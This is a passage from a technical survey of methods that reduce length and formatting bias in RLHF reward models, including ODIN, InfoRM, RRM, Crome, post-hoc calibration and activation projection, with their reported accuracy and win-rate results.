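| ODIN | −0.07 | 57.9% | 54.9% | 61.0% | 206 | 28% / 31% |
| ALBM | −0.02 | 63.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 228 | 37% / 28% |

ODIN removed the accuracy gap here, and even reversed it slightly, but its overall accuracy fell by more than four points. ALBM kept a gap of 16 points and was the only debiased model to match more labels than the ordinary one. Its policy also won more comparisons than it lost, with answers 13% shorter. But the win rates are not corrected for length, so part of ALBM's lead over ODIN and the balanced data may come from GPT-4o preferring longer answers.

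ALBM's gain in accuracy did not generalise well. In four further tests, on two other datasets and with two other base models, it was more accurate than the ordinary reward model once and less accurate three times, by 0.3 to 1.7 points. It was more accurate than ODIN in all four tests, but its rewards still had correlations of 0.20 to 0.32 with length, and ODIN's correlation was closer to zero in three of the four.

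Removing length bias can lower a reward model's measured accuracy without removing useful information. Suppose people prefer the longer answer in 66% of pairs, as in ODIN's test data. A reward model whose choices are independent of which answer is longer will choose the longer one half the time. It can therefore match at most 84% of the labels, because it must choose the shorter answer in at least 16% of pairs where people preferred the longer one. If the longer answers in those pairs were better, the model has lost useful information, but if people chose them only because they were longer, the model has become more accurate about quality. Preference labels alone cannot show which of these happened.

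Bu and colleagues call pairs "length-sensitive" if people preferred the longer answer and "length-neutral" if they preferred the shorter one. This classification depends on which answer people preferred, not on the question, so poor accuracy on "length-sensitive" pairs could reflect either case.

They came closer to testing their claim with questions from four online forums, including ones on cooking and legal advice. They measured each reward model's accuracy after lengthening the preferred answers and shortening the rejected ones, then again after doing the reverse. The difference between the two accuracies shows how much the model relies on length. ALBM's reliance roughly tracked the correlation between length and human ratings in each forum, while ODIN's was low in all four. ALBM had learned where people favour length, but the ratings may contain a length bias, which it would also learn.

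Zhao and colleagues concede a similar point about FiMi-RM, noting that users sometimes ask explicitly for longer answers.

### Limiting information instead of correlation

*InfoRM* (2024) doesn't single out length. It uses an information bottleneck, which makes the reward model compress each answer before scoring it. The network turns the answer into the mean and spread of a bell curve, draws a representation S from that curve, and computes the reward from S. As *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) sets out, training maximises

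log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) − β · Σ KL(p(S|x, y) ‖ ψ(S)),

where the sum covers both answers in the pair and ψ is a distribution that does not depend on the answer. The KL divergence charges the model for making S depend on the answer, and β sets the price (it is unrelated to the KL coefficient in RLHF). If ψ is a standard bell curve, moving one component of S by one standard deviation costs 0.5 nats. The model therefore keeps a piece of information only if it improves the predicted preferences enough to pay for itself.

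Compression should remove details unrelated to the labels, but it may keep length, which helps predict the labels and is a single number that takes little information to encode. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, similarly argue that without an explicit constraint on the biased feature, compression cannot guarantee that the bias goes away.

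Their own method, called DIR, names the feature. It uses mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Mutual information is zero only if the two quantities are independent, so it also detects relations that a Pearson correlation would miss. The objective is to maximise

I(predicted preference; x, y₁, y₂) − λ · I(predicted preference; b),

where b describes the unwanted difference between the two answers, for example which of them is longer. Neither quantity is practical to compute exactly. For the first, Li and colleagues use a lower bound, and maximising it turns out to be the same as minimising the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

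For the second, they use an upper bound. A helper network q tries to predict b from H, the reward model's last hidden states for both answers. In a batch of pairs, the estimate is

average over i of [log q(b_i | H_i) − average over j of log q(b_j | H_i)].

The estimate compares how well H_i predicts that pair's own b with how well it predicts the b of every pair in the batch. If the hidden states contain no information about b, the difference is zero. The reward model is trained to lower this estimate while the helper keeps learning to predict b. The estimate is a reliable upper bound only if the helper predicts b well, so a weak helper could miss a remaining bias.

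DIR compares the two answers to one prompt, so a reward model cannot satisfy it just by adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt, as it can with ODIN's correlation penalty. DIR can also handle categorical features, such as whether an answer uses a certain format. Li and colleagues tested it on length, format and sycophancy, and report that it reduced all three biases and improved the trained policies on several benchmarks.

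The objection about useful information applies more strongly to DIR than to ODIN, because DIR acts on the hidden states and not just on the score. If one answer covers five points and another covers two, the first is probably longer, so removing every trace of length from the hidden states would also remove the number of points. The weight λ determines how strongly training removes length information, and a developer has to choose it without knowing how much of the preference for length is justified.

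### Separating causes without naming them

A developer can only use ODIN or DIR against a bias that they have thought of. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to avoid this requirement with CausalRM, which extends InfoRM. It compresses the embedding of each answer into two parts, z_c for the features that cause people to prefer an answer and z_nc for everything else. Only z_c feeds the reward. The loss combines four elements:

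- the usual ranking loss, computed from z_c;
- a KL charge on both parts, as in InfoRM;
- a reconstruction error, which keeps z_c and z_nc together from losing the content of the original embedding;
- an adversarial term, in which an extra head tries to predict the preference from z_nc while the rest of the network learns to make it fail.

CausalRM was more accurate than an ordinary reward model, scoring 70.1% against 67.9% on mathematics and 72.3% against 70.6% on dialogue. On datasets unlike the training data, it gained 2.6 points in both domains. To measure length bias, Yang and colleagues grouped preferred solutions to mathematics problems by length and compared the groups' average rewards. For CausalRM, these averages had a standard deviation of 0.03. The other reward models varied much more and tended to penalise longer solutions. Fein and colleagues also found a bias against length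 in recent models.

They also tested a bias they had planted. In the training pairs, they put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test pairs, they put it before 30% of each, so it no longer indicated which answer was better. Accuracy on dialogues was lower than after training on clean data by 11.4 points for the ordinary reward model, 4.0 for InfoRM and 1.7 for CausalRM.

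The loss does not fully explain this result. The adversarial term removes from z_nc, the discarded part, anything that predicts the labels. In these training pairs the phrase predicts them well, as length does when labellers favour long answers. On its own, the term would push both features out of z_nc, and the ranking loss would reward the model for keeping them in z_c. The KL penalty may limit them, but it also limits useful features. A test on human labels with a known length bias would be more informative than the mathematics data, where the ordinary reward model preferred shorter solutions.

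In the same experiments, InfoRM resisted the planted phrase better than the ordinary reward model and was about as accurate on dialogues. But after RLHF on mathematics, the policy trained with it solved only 48.0% of the test problems, down from 66.9% before training, even though the reward InfoRM predicted kept rising. The policy trained with the ordinary reward model solved 67.8%. Yang and colleagues ran this comparison to evaluate their own method, so the settings may not have suited InfoRM.

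Hidden-state regularisation, a method from 2024, protects the reward model's general knowledge of language instead of separating features. A new reward head starts with random weights, and training it can distort the representations that the language model learned earlier. The method keeps the original output layer and adds a text-generation loss to the ranking loss:

(1 − α) · ranking loss + α · text-generation loss.

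A loss that keeps the reward model's representations useful for writing text should help it judge unfamiliar answers. But a language model also needs to represent how far an answer has progressed in order to stop at the right point, so this loss does not train the reward model to ignore length.

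## Balancing and augmenting the preference data

Loss terms that discourage length bias leave the preference pairs unchanged, so the reward model still trains on data in which longer answers win more often than they lose. Developers can instead change the data, either by removing pairs until length no longer predicts the winner or by adding pairs whose winner a reward model can't identify from length alone.

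### How little biased data is enough

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, compared preferred and rejected answers in four large preference datasets. Preferred answers were longer in all four, by 20% in Chatbot Arena, where users voted, and by 36% in AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 judged. The gap was only 13% in UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rated helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following separately. Zhang and colleagues suggest that rating specific qualities leaves less room for format to influence the label. People and GPT-4 both tended to favour bold text, lists and exclamation marks. GPT-4 also favoured emojis and links, but people did not.

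One study tested how much biased data it takes to bias a reward model. It started from 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs, deleted those that contained the format under test, and added a few pairs in which both answers had the same text but only the preferred one had the format. It then gave each reward model 200 answers with and without the format and counted how often the formatted version scored higher. An unbiased model would score the formatted version higher about 50% of the time.

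| Biased pairs added | Bold version scores higher | List version scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The smallest addition was at most about 100 pairs, and the largest was about 500. The Bradley–Terry loss helps explain why so few were enough. The two answers in an added pair differ only in format, so the model can lower its loss on the pair only by rewarding the format more. No pair has the opposite label, so the loss keeps falling as that reward grows. Deleting the formatted pairs had also removed every case in which an answer with a list was rejected. In ordinary data, where such answers are sometimes rejected, 100 extra pairs would probably matter less.

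The policies then amplified the bias. Zhang and colleagues trained a chat version of Llama-3-8B with DPO on pairs ranked by these reward models. This training increased its use of bold text and lists, even with the reward model trained without biased pairs. PPO and repeated rounds of DPO, in which the reward model scores the policy's latest answers, increased the formatting more than a single round of DPO.

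### Removing pairs from the data

Deleting every pair that contains an unwanted format discards much of the data when the format is common. Zhang and colleagues lost 57% of their data when they removed all pairs with bold text or lists. The reward model no longer favoured either format, but its accuracy on RewardBench, averaged over four categories, fell from 84.5% to 78.4%. Adding a second output head in the style of ODIN removed nearly as much of the bias without discarding data, and accuracy was 85.7%. For this test they left out the RewardBench pairs in which only one answer had the format.

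Developers can't delete length from the preference data, because every answer has one, but they can balance the pairs. Singhal and colleagues sorted pairs into bins 10 tokens wide by the difference in length between the preferred and the rejected answer. For example, if 300 preferred answers were about 20 tokens longer than the rejected ones and 200 were about 20 tokens shorter, they would drop 100 of the first group at random. After balancing, always choosing the longer answer is right about half the time.

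They also tried confidence-based truncation, which drops the easy pairs that they suspected made the model rely on length. They trained a new model on roughly half of the pairs, those for which an ordinary reward model had low confidence, meaning that the difference between its scores for the two answers was small when averaged over training. Their third remedy, augmentation, adds pairs with answers to other prompts.

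The table gives each reward model's accuracy on held-out labels and the average within-prompt correlation between reward and length.

| Training data | WebGPT accuracy | WebGPT correlation | Stack accuracy | Stack correlation | RLCD accuracy | RLCD correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5% | 0.72 | 70.0% | 0.55 | 80.0% | 0.67 |
| Balanced | 52.6% | −0.13 | 61.9% | −0.09 | 73.1% | 0.62 |
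| Truncated | 58.8% | 0.67 | 59.5% | 0.31 | 77.2% | 0.57 |
| Augmented | 62.5% | 0.35 | 72.6% | 0.37 | 80.0% | 0.43 |

Balancing removed the correlation with length on WebGPT, but the reward model became less accurate than the rule of always choosing the longer answer, which matches 55.7% of the labels. It had apparently learned little besides length from these pairs. On Stack it stayed slightly more accurate than that rule, so it had learned something besides length.

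The correlation barely changed on RLCD. But some of the remaining correlation of 0.62 could reflect quality, since longer answers may have more detail or a more helpful tone.

Truncation gave lower accuracy than augmentation on all three datasets, and Stack was the only one where it reduced the correlation more. When Singhal and colleagues removed RLCD's easy pairs, the model's confidence on the rest clustered near zero, as it had on WebGPT, the dataset with the strongest length bias, so the model had evidently learned more than length from the easy pairs.

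The next table gives the results after PPO. Lengths are in tokens, and win rates are against the policy trained with the ordinary reward model, as judged by AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators.

| Training data | WebGPT length | WebGPT win rate | Stack length | Stack win rate | RLCD length | RLCD win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 100 | 42% | 203 | 42% | 59 | 37% |
| Original | 230 | 50% | 257 | 50% | 94 | 50% |
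| Balanced | n/a | n/a | 148 | 57% | 82 | 44% |
| Truncated | 141 | 44% | 244 | 44% | 97 | 50% |
| Augmented | 139 | 49% | 256 | 58% | 112 | 44% |

Balancing worked best on Stack, where the policy's answers were shorter than the reference model's and still won 57% of comparisons with answers 109 tokens longer. An annotator bias towards long answers would have lowered this win rate. On WebGPT, augmentation prevented 70% of the increase in length and barely reduced the win rate. On RLCD, however, it lowered the correlation between length and reward among sampled answers from 0.67 to 0.43, yet the policy wrote longer answers than before. Weakening this correlation therefore does not guarantee that the policy will write shorter answers.

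### Answers borrowed from other prompts

Balancing works only for features that a developer has thought to measure, and correcting some biases can leave others worse. Zhang and colleagues tested the reward model FsfairX before and after other researchers fine-tuned it on pairs designed to counter several known biases, though the pairs did not explicitly address format. After the fine-tuning, the model favoured the version with bold text in 77.5% of cases, down from 95.5%, but it favoured the version with lists in 84%, up from 68.5%.

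Adding answers borrowed from other prompts doesn't require a list of biases. Length, bold text and tone are properties of the answer alone, while relevance also depends on the prompt. If an answer to a different question is paired with an on-topic one, the on-topic answer should be preferred however either is formatted.

Suppose a reward model adds 0.002 per word and 1 for staying on topic. For a prompt asking for the capital of Australia, it compares a 20-word answer that names the capital with a 320-word answer, borrowed from another prompt, on how to prune roses. The borrowed answer gets 0.6 more for length, so the on-topic answer leads by only 0.4 and the model gives it a 60% chance of winning. Because the on-topic answer is labelled the winner, training can lower the loss by reducing the reward per word or by raising the reward for staying on topic. If training only raises the topic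 reward from 1 to 5, the predicted chance becomes 99%, but the model still adds 0.002 per word when it compares two on-topic answers.

A tied pair removes that way out. Suppose the answer about roses competes with a 120-word answer about tides, again under the question about Australia. Neither deserves to win, but the longer one leads by 0.4. The loss for a tie is

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

where Δ is the difference between the two rewards, and it is lowest when Δ is zero. The topic reward can't help, since both answers are off topic, so training has to reduce the reward per word. Even this may not carry over completely. A flexible model could learn to ignore length in off-topic answers and still reward it in relevant ones.

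Singhal and colleagues add only pairs of the first kind. They took the rejected answer to a prompt, labelled it as preferred, and paired it with a preferred answer to another prompt. This gave them 25% more data, and adding 50% gave similar results. They say that the method does not target length directly, but rejected answers tend to be shorter than preferred ones, so the shorter answer in these pairs is probably labelled as preferred more often than not. That may explain part of the fall in correlation.

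Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, use both kinds. For each prompt they borrow the preferred and rejected answers from two other prompts, which gives six answers and 15 possible pairs. One is the original pair, eight have an answer to the prompt beating a borrowed one, and six have two borrowed answers tying. Half of the prompt's own answers and half of the borrowed ones were originally preferred, so length should not predict the winner in the eight new pairs. In the original data the preferred answer was longer about 60% of the time. Adding all eight pairs would lower this to about 51%.

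Most of these pairs are too easy to teach the model much. Liu and colleagues therefore scored a random half of them with an ordinary reward model and kept those on which its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. They kept about a third of the scored pairs, which increased the training set from 700,000 to 2.4 million. The filter probably also reduces length bias, because a biased model is most often wrong when a short on-topic answer is paired with a long borrowed one. In the filtered data, preferred answers were on average shorter than rejected ones.

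Liu and colleagues trained a model based on Gemma-2-9B that reads both answers together and predicts which one is better, instead of scoring each separately. The extra pairs raised its average accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy on difficult chat prompts rose from 51.5% to 65.6%, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. They suggest that superficial features matter less in mathematics and code.

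The next table compares policies on AlpacaEval, by win rate against GPT-4 with and without the correction for length.

| Selection or training | Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 64 | Ordinary | 40.5% | 57.6% | 2,992 |
| Best of 64 | RRM | 62.8% | 63.0% | 1,770 |
| DPO | Ordinary | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 |
| DPO | ODIN | 48.3% | 37.1% | 1,559 |
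| DPO | RRM | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 |
| DPO | RRM without ties | 51.7% | 43.2% | 1,722 |

Answers with RRM were 29% to 41% shorter than with the ordinary model, and they won more often even before the correction for length. ODIN gave the shortest answers but had the lowest raw win rate. Leaving out the ties made almost no difference, so nearly all the improvement here came from the pairs with a winner.

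Liu and colleagues also planted a bias by putting "Sure, here is the response:" before 10% of the preferred answers in the training data. They then added the phrase at random to between 5% and 50% of a policy's answers and used each reward model to pick the best of 8 or 64. RRM picked answers with the phrase less often than the ordinary model did. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also reports that comparing answers across prompts is effective. It extends the training data with adversarial samples, which are answers chosen to expose a reward model's errors.

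The labels depend on the assumption that even a rejected answer suits its own prompt better than an answer borrowed from another prompt. This can fail for requests that a model should refuse. A refusal such as "I can't help with that" fits many harmful prompts, but RRM labels a borrowed refusal as worse than a harmful answer written for the prompt. The evidence on whether this matters is mixed. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on safety prompts rose from 78.5% to 83.9%. When other researchers applied the method to UltraFeedback with the same base model, safety accuracy fell from 77.5% to 74.7% for a model that reads both answers together but rose from 69.3% to 73.1% for a Bradley–Terry model.

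### Changing one quality at a time

Those researchers were Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. They argue that borrowed answers teach relevance but little about finer differences between relevant answers. Their method, Crome, has a language model write new answers in three steps:

1. Gemini 2.0 Flash lists five qualities that should determine which answer is better, such as factual accuracy.
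2. It rewrites rejected answers to improve one quality and preferred answers to make one worse, changing as little else as possible. Each rewrite forms a pair with its original, and the better version is the winner.
3. The method takes pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, places them under an unrelated question and labels them as ties.

Suppose an answer gives the correct boiling point of water and the rewrite gives a wrong one in the same format and number of words. The reward model can rank this pair correctly only by judging accuracy. But the pair doesn't change the reward for length, because in the Bradley–Terry loss a pair changes the reward per word in proportion to the difference in length, which is zero here. Any direct pressure against length has to come from the ties or from rewrites in which the better version is shorter.

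Filtering out pairs that an ordinary reward model already ranked well left a training set about 3.5 times as large as the original set of 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The table gives accuracy for models based on Gemma-2-9B. The reWordBench benchmark changes RewardBench's prompts and answers in ways that should not affect the ranking, for example by paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text. Its data were not public, so Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description.

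| Model type | Training data | UltraFeedback | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads both answers | Original | 74.6% | 81.2% | 60.0% |
| Reads both answers | RRM | 75.2% | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| Reads both answers | Crome | 74.0% | 87.8% | 72.7% |
| Bradley–Terry | Original | 74.6% | 79.1% | 61.5% |
| Bradley–Terry | RRM | 74.8% | 83.5% | 65.7% |
| Bradley–Terry | Crome | 74.0% | 85.5% | 69.8% |

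Crome was slightly less accurate on labels similar to its training labels and considerably more accurate elsewhere, as one would expect if it relied less on features specific to UltraFeedback. The gain over RRM came mostly from safety and reasoning, but on difficult chat prompts Crome's Bradley–Terry model scored 65.8%, compared with 69.2% for RRM.

Some of the improvement may come from the editing model's knowledge rather than the design of the pairs. When the weaker Gemma-3-27B generated the rewrites, Crome's lead over RRM fell from 5.3 to 2.6 points on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench. Srivastava and colleagues take the remaining lead as evidence that the causal design matters, although this editor was still three times the size of the reward model.

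In best-of-32 selection, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice to RRM's in 45% of cases and RRM's in 22%, with ties in the rest. These accuracy and win-rate results don't measure how much reward the model still gives for extra words.

### Controlling length directly

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, apply the same idea to length. In natural data, longer answers usually say more, so comparing them with shorter ones can't separate the value of the content from the effect of the words. Kim and colleagues therefore have a language model write two kinds of variant:

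- Like content, unlike length: the variant conveys the same meaning in more or fewer words.
- Like length, unlike content: the variant omits or replaces information, adds detail or turns a figure of speech into a literal description, at about the same length.

The first kind diagnoses the bias. If the reward model scores answer A above answer B but reverses the ranking when A is shortened without losing content, length probably determined the original ranking. Kim and colleagues then retrain the reward model on selected variants, so that it must rely on content when length is uninformative. They report that this reduced the length bias in the rewards and led to more concise policy outputs.

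They argue that repeated comparisons at equal length gradually weaken the influence of length. By the arithmetic above, an equal-length pair does not directly change a simple reward per word. It can help indirectly, by training the model to detect content that it previously scored by length, or by replacing pairs that produced the bias.

The response-conditioned model that Cai and colleagues proposed in 2025 adds length instructions to the prompt. Suppose two answers of 80 and 300 words are equally good. If the prompt asks for at most 100 words, the shorter one should win, and if it asks for at least 200, the longer one should. The answers are the same in both cases, so a general preference for long or short answers cannot explain both labels, and the model has to compare length with the request. This may not remove length bias on prompts without length instructions, where padding is usually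 a problem. Kim and colleagues object that this method and RRM control the differences between answers only loosely.

### When an edit changes more than one thing

A program can remove bold formatting by deleting the markers, without changing any words, but halving an answer's length requires choosing which words to cut. A language model asked to do this may also drop a fact, change the tone or turn a list into prose. The reward model then learns from all of these changes, although the label was meant to cover only length.

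Suppose an editor shortens an answer from 300 to 150 words and loses two facts, each worth 0.1 in reward. If the developer labels the two versions as a tie, the difference in their rewards, 0.2 + 150b, must equal zero, where b is the reward per word. If the reward for each fact stays at 0.1, b is −0.0013, so the model penalises length. Such labelling errors are one possible way data curation could produce reward models that mark down long but correct answers, like the newer models Fein and colleagues tested.

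Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting an answer to improve one quality can change other features, as when a clearer answer also becomes longer. They cite earlier work in which language models asked to make one change to a text also made it more formal or removed HTML tags. RRM avoids this problem because it uses only existing answers, but Crome does not. Crome's ties are meant to correct for it. If the clearer, longer rewrite is preferred to the original when paired with the right question, the same two texts are labelled a tie when paired with an unrelated one, so the reward model learns not to reward the extra length by itself. As with RRM, that lesson may apply only to off-topic answers. Crome's mathematical guarantee does not cover the problem, since it assumes that changing a quality leaves all spurious features unchanged.

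The Crome experiments also included ties that stay on topic. The editor either rewrites the rejected answer to match the preferred one's content while keeping its own style, or paraphrases an answer. Every kind of tie improved on training without ties. Ties with unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench, and ties with matched content worked best on reWordBench, so on-topic ties may teach something that off-topic ones do not. However, inspection showed that the rewritten content did not match perfectly. Crome's other safeguards include automated checks such as fluency scores, but a fluent rewrite can still be longer than its original.

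Kim and colleagues explicitly assume that an editor can change an answer's length while preserving its content, and that any preference between answers of equal length reflects content. The second assumption can fail if one answer has a list or a more confident tone. To check length, they sort answers into five equally filled bins, from very short to very long, and treat answers in the same bin as equally long. The top bin has no upper limit, so answers of 500 and 900 tokens could count as equally long. At 0.002 in reward per token, the extra 400 tokens would add 0.8, which would be mistaken for a difference in content.

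## Correcting reward scores after training

Reducing length bias with balanced data or rewritten answers requires training a new reward model. A developer who already has a reward model can correct its scores or change a few of its internal activations. These corrections need no new preference labels and take little computation. Each depends on an estimate of how much reward comes from length or another unwanted feature, so errors in that estimate carry over into the corrected scores.

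### Subtracting the average reward at each length

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, treat a reward as the sum of an unbiased score and a bias that depends only on the answer's length:

r(x, y) = r*(x, y) + b(|y|).

To estimate b, they score a large batch of answers and average the rewards among answers of similar length. The corrected score is the original reward minus the average for that length. The following table applies this correction to nine invented answers.

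| Length | Rewards | Average | Corrected rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 100 words | 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.3, −0.1, 0.4 |
| About 200 words | 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 | 1.0 | −0.2, 0.0, 0.2 |
| About 400 words | 0.9, 1.1, 1.6 | 1.2 | −0.3, −0.1, 0.4 |

The best 100-word answer originally scores 0.9, which is 0.2 less than the middle 400-word answer. After the correction it leads by 0.5, because its score is far above the average for its length and the longer answer's score is slightly below the average for its length. The average score rises by 0.005 per word between 100 and 200 words and by 0.001 per word after that. Calibration accounts for this change in slope, which a fixed penalty per word can't do.

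The result depends on which answers count as similar in length. A wide range of lengths mixes answers with different biases, and a narrow one leaves too few answers to average. The main version of the method therefore uses locally weighted regression. For each length, it selects a fixed share of all the answers, those closest to that length, and fits a straight line through their rewards, giving the nearest answers the most weight. It then repeats the fit with less weight on answers far from the line, so that outliers don't distort it. Calibrating 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor, and Huang and colleagues report that a few hundred answers are enough for an effective correction.

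The method assumes that longer answers in the batch are, on average, no better than shorter ones. If the 400-word answers in the example really were 0.2 better than the 200-word ones, calibration would remove that advantage too. Hu and colleagues found that human judges often prefer detailed answers to ordinary ones, so the assumption is doubtful for open-ended prompts.

### Calibration on benchmarks and in DPO

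Huang and colleagues calibrated 33 reward models on RewardBench, using the benchmark's own 5,970 answers for the fit. The average size of the rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02, while a fixed penalty of 0.001 per character reduced it to 0.21. The procedure should produce a value near zero on the answers used to fit it, so the accuracy figures are more informative. Accuracy rose most, by 3.11 points on average, when they subtracted the fixed penalty before calibrating. Four of the 33 models became less accurate, by about one point at worst. Calibrating on the number of headers, lists and bold phrases instead of length raised accuracy by 1.86 points.

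Huang and colleagues also used eight reward models to rank 184 language models by their answers to AlpacaEval's instructions. A good ranking should change little when someone tells a language model to be brief or detailed. They measured this with the normalised variance of a model's win rate across such prompts. The variance was 12% to 38% under the fixed penalty and 9% to 12% under calibration. The penalty had no useful effect on one reward model's ranking, because reward scales differ and 0.001 per character can be negligible on one scale and large on another. Calibration takes its scale from the rewards. Its rankings agreed with Chatbot Arena's about as well as those from AlpacaEval's length-control regression, which also requires the identity of the model that wrote each answer.

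Reward models picked the best and worst of five answers to each of 60,000 instructions, and DPO trained the language models on these pairs. Calibrating the rewards before picking the pairs raised the length-controlled win rate by about 9.5 points for Llama-3-8B Instruct and about 7 points for Gemma-2-9B. It also reduced the loss of accuracy that DPO caused on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following.

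### Removing a direction from the activations

Fein and colleagues correct the reward model's internal representation of an answer, the embedding h from which the reward head computes the score. They collected h for short and long correct solutions to the same GSM8K problems and computed a direction, called a probe, from the difference between the two averages:

p = (h̄_long − h̄_short) / ‖h̄_long − h̄_short‖.

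They then remove the part of h that lies along p:

h′ = h − α(p · h)p.

Setting α = 1 removes all of h's component along p, which is called null-space projection. To correct several biases at once, they first make the probes perpendicular to one another and then subtract h's component along each.

If the reward head is a single linear layer, so that r = w · h, the corrected reward is

r′ = r − α(w · p)(p · h).

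Here p · h measures how far the representation points in the "long" direction, and w · p is the reward the head gives for each unit of it. Suppose w · p is 0.5, and p · h is 1 for a short answer and 4 for a long one. Projection with α = 1 subtracts 0.5 from the short answer's reward and 2.0 from the long one's, so the long answer loses 1.5 relative to the short one. If w · p is −0.5, meaning the reward model penalises length, the long answer gains 1.5 instead. The same procedure works on both kinds of length bias, so the developer doesn't have to know in advance which kind a model has.

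If the reward head is linear, replacing its weights w with w − α(w · p)p gives exactly the same rewards without changing h. A developer can therefore make this correction once in the weights instead of every time the model scores an answer. HARVE, a method from June 2026, also edits the reward head.

### Length, hedging and position

The table gives each reward model's accuracy with long correct GSM8K solutions minus its accuracy with short ones, in percentage points. Without length bias, the difference would be zero.

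| Reward model | Before projection | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 | +0.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −11.8 | −3.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −13.9 | −3.1 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −7.5 | −5.5 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25.0 | −6.4 |

The projection removed most of the gap in four of the five models, and accuracy on short solutions hardly changed in the four newer ones. DeBERTa, which was already at chance on short solutions, ended with accuracy below 50% on both kinds of solution.

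Fein and colleagues built a second probe from pairs of answers that differ only in whether they begin with an admission of uncertainty. Before projection, hedging a correct answer reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6 points. Afterwards, the effect ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 3.6. On multiple-choice GSM8K problems, the four newer models now scored the hedged version of a wrong answer above the plain version in 52% to 66% of cases, up from less than 6%. On problems they ranked correctly, they still scored the plain version of the right answer higher 60% to 74% of the time, so they had not simply switched to scoring hedged answers higher.

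Removing a whole direction can also remove useful information. Fein and colleagues also tested answers that ended with a statement of low, medium or high confidence, and measured the correlation between the confidence level a reward model preferred and whether the answer was correct. Full projection raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. With α = 0.5, the correlation for Skywork-Llama-8B stayed at 0.35. A developer therefore has to tune the strength of the projection for each reward model, much as with a length penalty.

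Correction was less effective against position bias, the tendency to favour an option because of its place in a list. The standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across the four positions on multiple-choice GSM8K problems fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points, but for the newer models it fell by less than 3 points or not at all.

The length probe lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The largest drops were about 2 points, for DeBERTa and the AllenAI model.

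### Sycophancy and model style

Projection did not correct the bias towards agreeing with the user. Fein and colleagues built a probe from answers that agree or disagree with a suggestion in the prompt. For Skywork-Qwen-8B on BigBench, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, projecting it out cut agreement with wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions the model had otherwise got wrong, agreement with correct suggestions also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. The AllenAI model got worse in both respects on multiple-choice GSM8K problems, with agreement rising from 76% to 89% for wrong suggestions and falling from 96% to 28% for correct ones.

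To see why, they trained linear classifiers to distinguish two kinds of answer using only h, removed the direction each classifier used, and trained again. They scored each classifier by the chance that it ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is guessing. For long and short answers in the AllenAI model, the score fell from 0.996 to 0.509 after one removal, so a single direction held nearly all the information. In Skywork-Qwen-0.6B it fell only from 1.00 to 0.77, which suggests that this smaller model represents length along several directions. Agreement with a wrong suggestion and agreement with a correct one were hard to separate even before any removal, with scores of 0.49 to 0.77, so a projection that removes the first will tend to remove the second too.

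Fein and colleagues also class sensitivity to particular language models' writing styles as resistant, arguing that style is mixed up with content and varies with the prompt. Their classifier test supports this less clearly, because removing one direction lowered the scores for style from 0.66–0.85 to 0.53–0.62, much as it did for length.

### Holding neurons at their median

Shinoda and colleagues intervene throughout the network, in individual neurons. Their method, CIRM, targets five features: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text and the share of words that the answer repeats from the prompt. It has three steps:

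1. Run the reward model on 500 RewardBench examples and record each neuron's activation at the last token.
2. For each feature, select the neurons whose activations have the strongest positive and negative rank correlations with it.
3. When scoring new answers, fix these neurons at their median activation from step 1.

The aim is to estimate what the rewards would be if the answers did not differ in these features. Most of the selected neurons were in early layers, which suggests that reward models pick up such features before they process much of the meaning. Shinoda and colleagues tuned the number of neurons per feature on the same 500 examples, and fixed 1.7% of the neurons in GRM, a reward model with 2 billion parameters, and 0.085% of those in the larger FsfairX.

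The intervention barely changed accuracy. On RewardBench pairs where the preferred answer was shorter, FsfairX's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 78.0% and GRM's from 89.3% to 89.4%. Shinoda and colleagues emphasise that the method avoids the usual trade-off, since accuracy did not fall on pairs where the preferred answer was longer. However, most of the bias in FsfairX remained.

They then repeated Huang and colleagues' DPO experiment with these two reward models. The table gives AlpacaEval win rates, first with length control and then without it.

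| Correction | Llama-3-8B, GRM | Llama-3-8B, FsfairX | Gemma-2-9B, GRM | Gemma-2-9B, FsfairX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5 / 47.5 | 37.8 / 49.7 | 58.8 / 57.2 | 55.3 / 58.6 |
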